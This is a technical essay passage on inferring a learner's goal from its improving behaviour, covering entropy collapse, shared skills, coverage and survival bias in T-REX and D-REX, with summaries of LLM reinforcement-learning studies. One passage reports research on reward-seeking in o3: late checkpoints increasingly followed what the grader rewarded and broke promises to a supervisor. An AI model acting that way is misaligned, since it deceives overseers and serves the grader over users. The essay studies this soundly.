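But the leading direction includes some movement in red blocks as well as generic skill. Precision accounts for 87 per cent of the average squared change, not 99.

The 99 per cent figure also doesn't account for sign. A robot whose goal is to keep red blocks *out* of the bin has ω = (0, −1), and its features change by (−3, −2), so it becomes less precise. For half of all random goals, the robot moves backwards along the leading direction in this way. Generic skill grows under most goals only if most goals reward getting things done. That is probably true of the goals people train robots for, but it is an assumption that doesn't follow from the algebra.

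### When the steps are not small

The approximation αGω fails if a single update changes the policy a lot. Algorithms such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it. Ignoring momentum, this replaces G with JPJᵀ at a given step, where P is the rescaling. The overlap between features remains, but its size can change.

An exact result covers larger steps. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible outputs as a population and a training update as selection. The update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor. If a trait is a fixed property of an output, its average level changes by exactly the covariance between that factor and the trait. Biologists call this the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. A trait that earns no reward still spreads if the outputs that have it become more probable for some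 other reason. Soubki and colleagues compare this with Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which were selected only for tameness but within a few generations also had floppy ears and curled tails.

Their clearest experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions in the test had almost no effect. The questions had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess. The model learned to follow suggestions only when they were more accurate than guessing.

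In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it learned to solve word problems. The step-to-step changes predicted by the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the observed changes. This is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks, because the equation holds by definition. The match shows that they estimated its terms accurately, and it would be just as close if the unrewarded traits had barely moved. They describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than to forecast them.

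The timing is more suggestive. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start mostly rose until about training step three to five of 20 and then levelled off, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. A model that learned broadly useful habits first and refined its task performance later would show this pattern. But the researchers did not identify what the features represent, so it is unclear whether they are generic.

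### Why many goals might need the same parameters

The numbers in G were invented, and a different matrix would give a different result. Supporting the thesis requires a reason to think that real learners have large, positive overlaps between generic skills and most goals.

Part of the reason is that some behavior is useful for many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible reward functions. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, for instance by avoiding a state the agent can't leave. A block robot that knocks every block onto the floor can't easily bin the red ones or stack the blue ones, so it probably has to learn not to do that whatever its goal at the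 table.

The result has exceptions, and Turner and colleagues give one in which the action leading to higher POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A simple layout gives the same numbers. A traveller can go to junction A or junction B. A leads to one destination of its own and also to B, which leads to two more. If each destination's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best one within reach is worth 3/4 on average from A and 2/3 from B, so A has more POWER. But going straight to B is quicker when one of B's destinations is the best, so the traveller should go to A only if A's own destination is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

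More importantly here, the theorem describes optimal policies and does not cover how a learner improves. A robot could keep its options open from its first attempt, in which case this skill would contribute nothing to the mean difference.

A precise robot arm could always add random jitter to its movements and behave like a clumsy one, so its best available return is at least as high as the clumsy arm's, whatever the goal. Precision is therefore useful for many goals and harmful for none. Even so, a learner may not become precise, since a robot that earns points for sweeping blocks off the table may do well enough with wild swings.

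### Generic skills often come first

Success at a task often comes late because it requires several skills. Suppose the robot must reach a red block, grip it and carry it to a bin, and each step works with probability p, independently of the others. The attempt then succeeds with probability p³. If each skill has its own parameter, gradient learning improves all three equally, and a small increase in each probability raises the probability of success by about 3p² times that amount.

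This factor is 0.03 at p = 0.1, so success hardly changes as the skills improve, but it is 2.4 at p = 0.9, so success rises faster than any of the skills. G has therefore changed during learning, because how strongly success responds to the skills depends on how good the robot is.

| Part of the history | Rise in each skill | Rise in success rate | Success's share of squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
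| p from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.124 | 3% |
| p from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.604 | 43% |
| p from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.728 | 22% |

The first half of this history shows almost entirely generic improvement, so an observer who sees all of it learns much more about the goal than one who sees only that half. This matters for T-REX because its robot experiments used only poor trajectories. The early part of a history leaves the most room to improve on the learner, but it may also reveal the least about the learner's goal.

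Successes are also rare early on, which makes the goal even harder to infer from that part of the history. Twelve attempts spread evenly over the first half of this history have about a 60 per cent chance of including no successes. The count of red blocks is then zero in every attempt, so a ranking loss gives it no weight. The observer would have to rely on subtler signs of the goal, such as which blocks the arm approaches.

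A learner can also begin with a crude version of its goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learns to find cheese in a grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes, and otherwise it can be anywhere. During training, the agent first moves up and left with equal probability. It then heads reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can. It goes straight to the cheese only in the last phase.

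This supports the idea that coarse behaviour comes before fine behaviour, but "go up and left" is not a generic skill. An agent whose cheese was usually at the bottom right would presumably learn to go down and right. An observer who saw only the early phases would learn something about this agent's goal but would wrongly conclude that the goal was to reach the corner.

Sometimes the recorded features never include the goal. If the observer logs only the arm's joint angles and speeds, no separate feature will reflect its success with red blocks. The recorded improvement then consists of movement skill and whatever traces the goal leaves in the movements. In this case, generic skill dominates almost trivially because of what the observer chose to record.

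### How large is the shared part in practice?

Research on language models gives evidence that one direction can dominate learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions. They kept only the largest direction, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model.

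Keeping only the dominant direction recovered an average of 99 per cent of the fully trained models' reasoning performance across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. This direction also evolved almost linearly during training, so early checkpoints were enough to extrapolate it. The same models showed neither property when they learned by imitating worked answers, so the pattern seems to be specific to reinforcement learning. A follow-up, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), reports that adding further directions back makes almost no difference to performance.

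The 99 per cent figure is slightly inflated, because Cai and colleagues divide one model's accuracy by the other's, and the original model could already solve some of the problems. "One direction" here means one per weight matrix, and a large model has hundreds of weight matrices.

The more serious problem for the thesis is that a dominant direction need not be generic. Each model was trained and tested on reasoning, so the dominant direction could be the goal-specific part. Settling this would require training the same model for different goals and comparing the directions. The finding also concerns weights, whereas an observer sees only the learner's behaviour, and a change along one direction in the weights can alter many features of behaviour at once, in different proportions. The finding makes a simple main direction in reinforcement learning more plausible, but it gives no reason to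 think that the direction consists of generic skill.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's o3 model, comes closer to showing a generic trait that grows. It tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any graded task, so this inclination resembles a generic skill, although it is also partly a motive.

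A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another, and trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' coding styles shows whose preference the model follows. They checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

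They then tested checkpoints from an o3 capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader rose during the run. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference between them changed comparatively little. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives an example in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

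This is good evidence that a trait useful across many tasks can grow without anyone aiming for it. It does not show that the trait dominated what o3 learned, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare its growth with growth in coding ability or anything else. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Someone watching o3's outputs improve would mostly miss the trait, since revealing it took specially trained copies. A generic trait can therefore grow and still contribute little to the mean difference between early and late behaviour.

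*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such traits in models like o3, which train on many kinds of task. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

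A toy version of αGω gives the same result. Suppose a learner's reward is its average score on N tasks. Each unit of a shared skill's parameter adds 0.5 to every score, while each unit of a task's private skill parameter adds 1 to that task's score alone. The gradient is then 0.5 for the shared parameter and 1/N for each private one. The shared parameter therefore moves five times as far as any private parameter when there are ten tasks, but only half as far as the private parameter when there is one task.

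The block robot has a single task. If variety drives the growth of general strategies, evidence from language models trained on a wide range of problems may overstate how much such strategies would grow in a learner with one fixed goal. The framework also describes which traits spread within one training run, but the thesis depends on a comparison between learners with different goals, which the framework does not make.

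### The missing test

None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would train many learners in the same environment, from the same starting policy, with different goals. For example, some robots would bin red blocks, while others would stack blue ones, sort by size or clear the table. The experimenter would record the same features for every learner, including the features that matter for each goal, and compute each learner's mean difference Δ.

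Suppose we add a third feature to the example, blue blocks stacked, which rises by 1 with steadiness and by 1 with a new parameter, *attraction to blue*. Steadiness raises all three features, because a nearly random robot occasionally drops one block on another and a steadier one does so more often. One learning step then changes precision, red blocks and blue blocks by (3, 2, 1) for the red-block robot and by (3, 1, 2) for the blue-block robot. The dot product of these changes is 13, and each has a squared length of 14. By this measure, which would be zero for unrelated changes, the robots share 93 per cent of their improvement, even though their reward functions have nothing in common.

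With real learners, luck would inflate the squared lengths. The experimenter could avoid this by training several learners for each goal and dividing the average dot product between learners with different goals by the average between learners with the same goal. The experimenter would first need to divide each feature by its within-stage deviation, because otherwise the choice of units could decide the result.

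The choice of goals could also determine whether generic skill changes more than the goal-specific part. Robots that bin red blocks and robots that bin blue ones will share more with each other than with a robot that tries to hold still. The list of goals should therefore include some that reward restraint, and the experimenter should fix the list before seeing any results. Training a few learners on a random reward unrelated to their behaviour would also help, because any change they share with the others comes from the training algorithm and not from skill.

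If the ratio were near 1 early in learning and fell as success became common, that would support the thesis in the form the three-skill example suggests. A ratio of 0.3 throughout would count heavily against it. Even with a high ratio, the goals could still be told apart. The two robots above share 93 per cent of their improvement, but one still bins more red blocks and the other stacks more blue ones. An observer who knew what the shared part looked like could subtract it.

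## Why does behaviour become less random, and what does that do to the learned reward?

Of the block robot's generic skills, decisiveness is the easiest to define exactly, because it is the reverse of policy entropy. If the policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), its entropy in that state is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

Suppose the robot can reach for a red block, reach for a blue one, push the pile or wait. If it chooses each option with probability ¼, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four options. If it reaches for red with probability 0.7 and chooses each of the others with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If those probabilities change to 0.97 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable. For these three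 policies, it is 4, 2.6 and 1.2.

Low entropy does not mean good choices, since a robot that always waits has an entropy of zero.

### Why success makes a policy more predictable

Reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, which is how much better the action turns out than the policy's average in that state. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give formulas for what this does to entropy. They assume that the policy stores a separate adjustable score for each action in each state. For an update called the natural policy gradient, with step size η and advantage A, the change is approximately

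$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a|s),\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the policy's more likely actions are also the better ones, and rises when the better actions are unlikely. The goal affects this change only through the advantages, so very different goals can produce the same fall in entropy.

With a step size of 1, this update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the robot that reaches for red with probability 0.7 earns a point for red and nothing for the other options, one update lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.55. If it earns the point for blue instead, the entropy first rises to 1.07, because the update moves probability away from red. The entropy stays near that level after the second update, drops to 0.83 after the third and then heads towards zero as blue takes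 over. In both cases the robot ends up almost perfectly predictable, reaching for red in the first and blue in the second.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for whether a single update raises or lowers entropy. Reinforcing an action typically lowers entropy if the action's surprise, −ln π(a|s), is smaller than the current entropy. This matches the example, where the entropy is 0.94 and the surprise is 0.36 for red and 2.30 for blue.

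Behaviour commonly becomes less random in the long run because, when a learner fully observes the state of its environment, some policy with no randomness is always optimal, whatever the reward. The learner can therefore stop acting randomly without losing reward, but it doesn't always have to. A robot with two equally convenient red blocks loses nothing by choosing between them at random, and designers often add a bonus for entropy to keep a learner exploring.

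Entropy can also fall when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that three small language models from different families all lost entropy while training on random rewards. The cause was clipping, a rule in many algorithms that limits how far one update can change an action's probability. With equal limits on increases and decreases, clipping pushed entropy down. An observer would see these models become more decisive, although they had no goal and gained no skill.

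### The Boltzmann model

A standard way to describe a learner that becomes more decisive is the *Boltzmann model*:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of an action, meaning the return the learner can expect after taking it, and β sets how strongly the choice depends on value. Suppose reaching for red has a value of 1, pushing the pile has a value of 0.5 because it may uncover a red block, and the other two options have a value of 0.

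| β | Reach for red | Push the pile | Reach for blue | Wait | Entropy | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 91.3% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.34 | 0.95 |

Between β = 1 and β = 5 the robot performs much better, but it ranks the actions in the same order. Differentiating the formula shows that, for any goal with the values held fixed, the average value rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of Q among the chosen actions, and entropy falls at β times that rate. So unless all the actions are equally good, raising β improves the learner's performance even though it has learned nothing new about which actions are good.

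Only the product βQ appears in the model, so an observer cannot infer β and the scale of the reward separately from behaviour. If the robot's reward goes from one point per red block to five, every Q is multiplied by five. A robot that earns one point per block with β = 5 acts exactly like one that earns five points with β = 1. If β rises from 1 to 5 during training, an observer who assumes it is always 1 would conclude that the learner's reward grew fivefold, when the learner's choices had only become less random.

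The ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. But it does mean that a rise in β adds little evidence about the goal. In this model, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is β times the difference in their values. The action frequencies at β = 1 therefore determine all the value differences up to a common factor, and those at β = 5 give the same differences with a larger factor. With limited data, the later stage can still help, since weak preferences are hard to distinguish from chance. But at a very high β, the robot takes the worse actions so rarely that the observer can't tell which of them is worst.

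The change in *behaviour* still depends on the goal. As β rises, each action's probability changes at a rate of π(a|s) times the gap between its value and the average. The red-block robot therefore shifts towards red blocks, and a blue-block robot shifts towards blue ones. Their entropies may fall by the same amount, but an observer who sees which blocks they reach for can easily tell them apart. The observer can't infer the goal from this shift only when the recorded features reflect how varied the actions are and not which actions they are.

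### How randomness reaches a reward defined on states

Because T-REX's reward scores states, decisiveness can affect it only through visible traces, such as fewer changes of direction.

In a simple example, a robot gripper slides along a rail, one step left or right at a time, with a red block at the right-hand end. It steps right with probability p, independently each time, so two consecutive steps go in opposite directions with probability 2p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of reversals in a 50-step clip falls from 24.5 to 8.8. It would fall by just as much if the robot were learning to reach a block on the left, so we can't infer the goal from the number of reversals.

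The reward networks that Brown and colleagues trained for Atari games with D-REX received four consecutive frames as one state, which is enough to show a change of direction, as a single frame is not. In the simulated-robot tasks, reversals would show up less directly, through their effect on speed. If an arm has some weight, alternating pushes largely cancel and it moves slowly, while consistent pushes build up speed, so a reward for speed would partly reward decisiveness.

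The same rise in p also moves the gripper an average of 40 steps to the right in each clip, compared with none before, and this movement does show the goal. It is a more reliable sign than the fall in reversals, because it increases by 6.9 within-stage standard deviations while the number of reversals falls by only 4.4. So a fall in entropy doesn't necessarily hide the goal.

But suppose the experimenter puts the block at a random end of the rail before each attempt. The average movement to the right is then zero at both stages, so it gets no weight in the learned reward, while reversals still fall by the same amount. The goal now appears only in the relation between the gripper's position and the block's. A linear reward can't use that relation unless the observer supplies it as a feature, and a neural network has to discover it.

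Generic traces can also occur at every step. Over a trajectory of 1,000 steps, the reversal rate has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so its fall from 0.5 to 0.18 is about 20 standard deviations. Suppose the block robot's late trajectories average three red blocks in the bin after 1,000 steps, and its early ones have none. If successes are independent, the late count has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the increase is less than two standard deviations. This is a reason to expect generic features to change more *relative to noise*, which shared parameters alone do not guarantee. It applies when the goal depends on rare events, but not to a goal such as running fast, which also provides evidence at every step.

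### Does entropy fall as language models improve?

Entropy is easy to measure in language models because they calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The experiments below measured entropy and performance directly, but didn't fit a reward to a learner's history. They therefore test whether learners become more decisive as they improve, but not whether a learned reward would reflect this.

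Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. They did nothing to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and accuracy rose. On average across the models, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance.

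They found that a simple formula fitted the relationship closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, accuracy rises by a whenever this number falls by one, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when only one option is left. For the Qwen2.5 models, constants fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve.

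A close fit does not show that the fall in entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if something else drove both. Cui and colleagues also broke the pattern by restraining updates on the small fraction of tokens that contributed most to the covariance in the formula for ΔH. With one version of this method, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary training, yet average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. They found no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and performance, and acknowledge that their formula may not be universal.

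Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the supposed trade between entropy and accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. In one run, they added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, still rose and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed.

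Jin and colleagues also measured rank correlations between entropy and accuracy, averaging accuracy over 64 attempts at each problem. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, even though the models had trained only on mathematics. It was +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and +0.42 on AIME 2024. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, it was between −0.15 and +0.09. If lower entropy reflected only greater skill, all of these correlations would be strongly negative.

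Jin and colleagues also found that entropy fell on prompts unrelated to mathematics, though by less, so the model became more decisive beyond the task it was rewarded for. After ordinary GRPO training, the model gave higher probability to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and the gap between them narrowed. Some of the lost entropy was therefore overconfidence, and a reward that favoured decisive behaviour would credit that overconfidence along with real skill.

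Work from 2026 also finds that the early drop is common. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, used the same model as Jin and colleagues and saw entropy fall from about 0.25 to nearly zero, most sharply in the first 50 steps. *PAEC* (2026) reports that entropy fell rapidly early on under all four training methods it compared, then settled at different levels.

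These later entropy levels are a poor guide to performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares six training objectives at two model sizes, and the ranking by entropy doesn't match the ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still solved 61 per cent of the MATH500 problems with the smaller model and 71 per cent with the larger. With another, which Cui and colleagues had designed to preserve entropy, training broke down and the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Where the randomness occurs may matter more. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues that raising entropy uniformly is not the same as raising the part that contributes to reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that rewarding low entropy itself helped models only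 briefly before making them worse.

The early drop in entropy probably matters most to an observer who ranks trajectories by time, because it makes the first trajectories easy to separate from the rest. It does little to separate later trajectories from each other. If the observer drew pairs at random from one of Cui and colleagues' runs, both trajectories would come from after step 200 in about 84 per cent of the pairs. Only about a quarter of the fall in entropy was still to come by then, but so was only about a quarter of the gain in performance, so the observer wouldn't learn much about the goal from these pairs either.

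### D-REX, where only the noise changes

D-REX is the purest test of a reward learned from decreasing randomness, because its trajectories improve only by becoming less random. Its demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, with one trajectory for each simulated robot and ten for each Atari game. D-REX takes a copy of the demonstrator and, at noise level ε, replaces each action the copy chooses with a random one with probability ε. It ranks the noisier trajectories lower, then learns a reward from this ranking using T-REX's loss.

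For the robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1, with five trajectories at each. For Atari, they used levels of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02, with 20 trajectories at each. The lowest Atari level isn't zero because a copy with no randomness can get stuck, for instance by never releasing a new ball in Breakout.

They reason that features more common in noisy trajectories probably lower the true reward and that features more common in clean ones probably raise it. They also advise ignoring features that are equally common at all noise levels. Together, these rules select any feature whose frequency changes with noise. Some of those features are part of the goal, but smooth movement is also more common at low noise whatever the demonstrator wants, so by the same reasoning it would count as part of the goal.

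If the learned reward captured *only* smoothness and other traces of decisiveness, a policy trained on it should do poorly at the actual tasks. In most cases, it beat the best demonstration:

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |
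| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX won on eight of the nine tasks, but the scores in the table somewhat overstate how well it did. Each D-REX score is the best of three training runs, and the Hopper score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On several games, an agent rewarded only for staying alive also did fairly well. Still, these results count against the strongest version of the thesis, because a ranking based only on randomness produced rewards good enough to improve on the demonstrator.

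This is possible because random actions make the policy less likely to succeed. In Brown and colleagues' simplified analysis, a copy that normally picks the right action 80 per cent of the time does so with probability 0.8(1 − ε) when a fraction ε of its actions are random, because a random action is almost never right when there are many to choose from. If binning a red block takes five right actions in a row, the chance of success is 33 per cent without noise, 8 per cent at ε = 0.25 and 1 per cent at ε = 0.5. Trajectories with less noise therefore have more binned red blocks and smoother movement, and the ranking loss can train the reward to favour both. Above ε = 0.5, the robot almost never succeeds, so comparisons among those trajectories train the reward to detect little besides randomness.

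Noise alone was not quite enough for the Atari games. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive, and some agents collected it by sitting at the start screen indefinitely. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four trajectories in which the player does nothing and ranking them last, so the reward network learned to score inaction low.

Ranking a real learner's history by time can also penalise bad habits that D-REX may reward. Suppose a demonstrator often knocks over a glass on the way to the bin. The copy does the same, but less often as noise is added. Knocking over the glass is therefore most common in the least noisy trajectories, which D-REX ranks highest, so D-REX may reward it. A learner that loses points for this may drop the habit as it improves. Its later trajectories would then contain fewer knocked-over glasses, so a ranking by time would penalise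 knocking over the glass.

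## Why do improving learners last longer and reach more states?

Acting less randomly usually changes where a learner goes and how long its attempts last. *State coverage* is how many different states a learner reaches, or how evenly it visits them. It can be measured within a single trajectory or across all the trajectories from one stage of learning, and the two can differ a lot. A robot that follows the same route around the table on every attempt has high coverage within each trajectory, but a hundred attempts reach no more states than one does.

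To measure evenness, let d(s) be the share of its time that the learner spends in state s. The effective number of states is then

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_s d(s)\,\ln d(s)\right)$$

The same calculation turned policy entropy into an effective number of options, but here it is applied to states instead of actions. A robot that spends 90 per cent of its time in one state and divides the rest equally among nine others reaches ten states, but its effective number of states is only 1.7.

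*Survival time* is the number of steps before an attempt ends, for example when a game character loses its last life. Surviving longer gives a learner more time to reach new states but doesn't guarantee that it will, since a robot that always waits can survive indefinitely in a single state.

### How coverage grows while actions become less random

A learner with more predictable actions reaches more states because random actions tend to undo each other. In the earlier example, a gripper on a rail steps right with probability p. In n steps, it visits about √(8n/π) different positions at p = 0.5 and about (2p − 1)n at a higher p. In a 50-step clip, that is about 11 positions at p = 0.5 and 41 at p = 0.9, even though the entropy of its choices is about half as high at p = 0.9. The gap widens with time because the random gripper needs four times as many steps to double its coverage.

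Random actions can also end an attempt early. Suppose each random action has a 2 per cent chance of knocking over the bin, which ends the attempt, and deliberate actions never knock it over. A robot that always acts randomly lasts 50 steps on average, and one that acts randomly a tenth of the time lasts 500.

In the rail example, coverage across a whole stage grows much less. A hundred random clips go in different directions and together cover roughly 40 positions, while a hundred clips at p = 0.9 mostly cover the same stretch of rail and reach only about 50.

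Coverage can also shrink. Suppose the block always sits ten steps to the right, and a skilled gripper goes straight to it and stays there. Each late clip then covers 11 positions, about as many as a random clip, but all the late clips together cover only those same 11, down from roughly 40. If a learner explores widely before it settles on a route, its coverage can grow and then shrink, so comparing its first and last attempts may show almost no change.

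T-REX's reward cannot represent coverage directly, because it adds up a score for each state and gives the tenth visit to a state the same score as the first. Coverage can affect the reward only through the states that late trajectories reach and early ones don't. If the block sits at a random end of a long rail, those states are the positions far from the middle, in both directions. A reward based only on the gripper's position would therefore favour being at either end over searching both. A policy trained on it would go to one end and stay there, finding the block about half the time.

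When coverage shrinks, the few states the learner still visits are better evidence of its goal. In the example with the block ten steps away, the learner spends most of its time in late clips at the block, so the reward would favour that position.

### How much of a learned reward is survival?

When both clips in a pair have the same length, as they do in T-REX's robot experiments and most of its Atari ones, the ranking loss doesn't measure whether staying alive is good. Adding 1 to every state's reward adds 50 to the total of every 50-step clip, so the difference between two clips doesn't change, and neither does the loss. But the added constant strongly affects a policy trained on the reward, because a longer game collects the extra 1 more times. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that if the rewards are negative, an agent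 will try to end the episode as quickly as it can.

In the Atari experiments with T-REX and D-REX, the researchers passed the learned reward through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before training a policy on it. They did this to keep the rewards on a manageable scale, but it also meant that the policy earned a positive reward for every step it stayed alive. That bonus alone might have explained the policy's performance.

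Brown and colleagues tested this for D-REX in 2019. They trained agents in the same way on a reward of +1 for every time step, with no learned reward at all:

| Game | Average demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 68.85 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 17,073.75 | 22,543.8 |
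| Seaquest | 524 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the survival reward reached about three-quarters of D-REX's score and beat even the best demonstration. So when a policy outperforms the learner on a game like these, that is weak evidence that its reward captured the learner's goal. Almost any reward that is positive everywhere might have done fairly well. On Pong, the survival reward did better than D-REX, though both did worse than the demonstrator. (T-REX's reward for Pong also came to favour long games.)

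In Enduro and Seaquest, however, D-REX's reward must have contained more than a constant bonus for being alive. An agent can prolong an episode of either game indefinitely by doing nothing, so an agent trained with only that bonus did not learn to play. D-REX beat the best demonstration in both games.

The rest wasn't necessarily the goal. Brown and colleagues found the Seaquest screens that D-REX's reward scored highest and lowest. The highest showed the player's submarine with no threat nearby, and the lowest showed it one frame before a shark destroyed it. They describe this as a sign that the network learned something meaningful about the game, which seems right. But avoiding sharks is a survival skill that would help a player with almost any aim in Seaquest. The Breakout network, by contrast, gave its highest score to a screen with many bricks destroyed, which is much closer to what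 earns points.

Some D-REX agents sat at the start screen instead of playing, a problem with the same source as the survival bonus. If sitting there earns 0.1 per step, 50,000 steps earn 5,000, while a 2,000-step game at 0.8 per step earns only 1,600. Brown and colleagues' remedy is to rank do-nothing trajectories last. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best policy in very risky settings. An observer who doesn't know the learner's goal can't safely add such examples, since the goal might be to hold still.

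### Clips that start later in the game

T-REX requires that the clip from the better trajectory start no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which further favors any feature that grows during an episode. Brown and colleagues used this rule to avoid comparing the end of a poor game with the start of a good one. In Breakout, for example, a poor player's last clip may show more broken bricks than a good player's first clip, so labeling the good player's clip as better would count against breaking bricks.

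The rule also makes the better clip start later on average. The algorithm picks the worse clip's start first. If both episodes have length T and each start time is spread evenly over its allowed range, the worse clip starts on average at T/2 and the better one at 3T/4. Anything that accumulates over an episode will therefore be higher on average in the better clip, even if the two trajectories are equally good. Longer survival adds to the effect, since a better episode that lasts twice as long has an average clip start of 1.25T.

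This can reverse the sign of a feature in the learned reward. Suppose the block robot knocks blocks onto the floor at a steady rate during each attempt, eight per attempt early in its history and six later on. Randomly chosen clips would show an average of four blocks on the floor for early attempts and three for late ones, so the learned reward would correctly penalise blocks on the floor. Under T-REX's rule, the early clips still average four but the late ones average 4.5, so the reward would favour blocks on the floor even though the robot was getting better at avoiding them.

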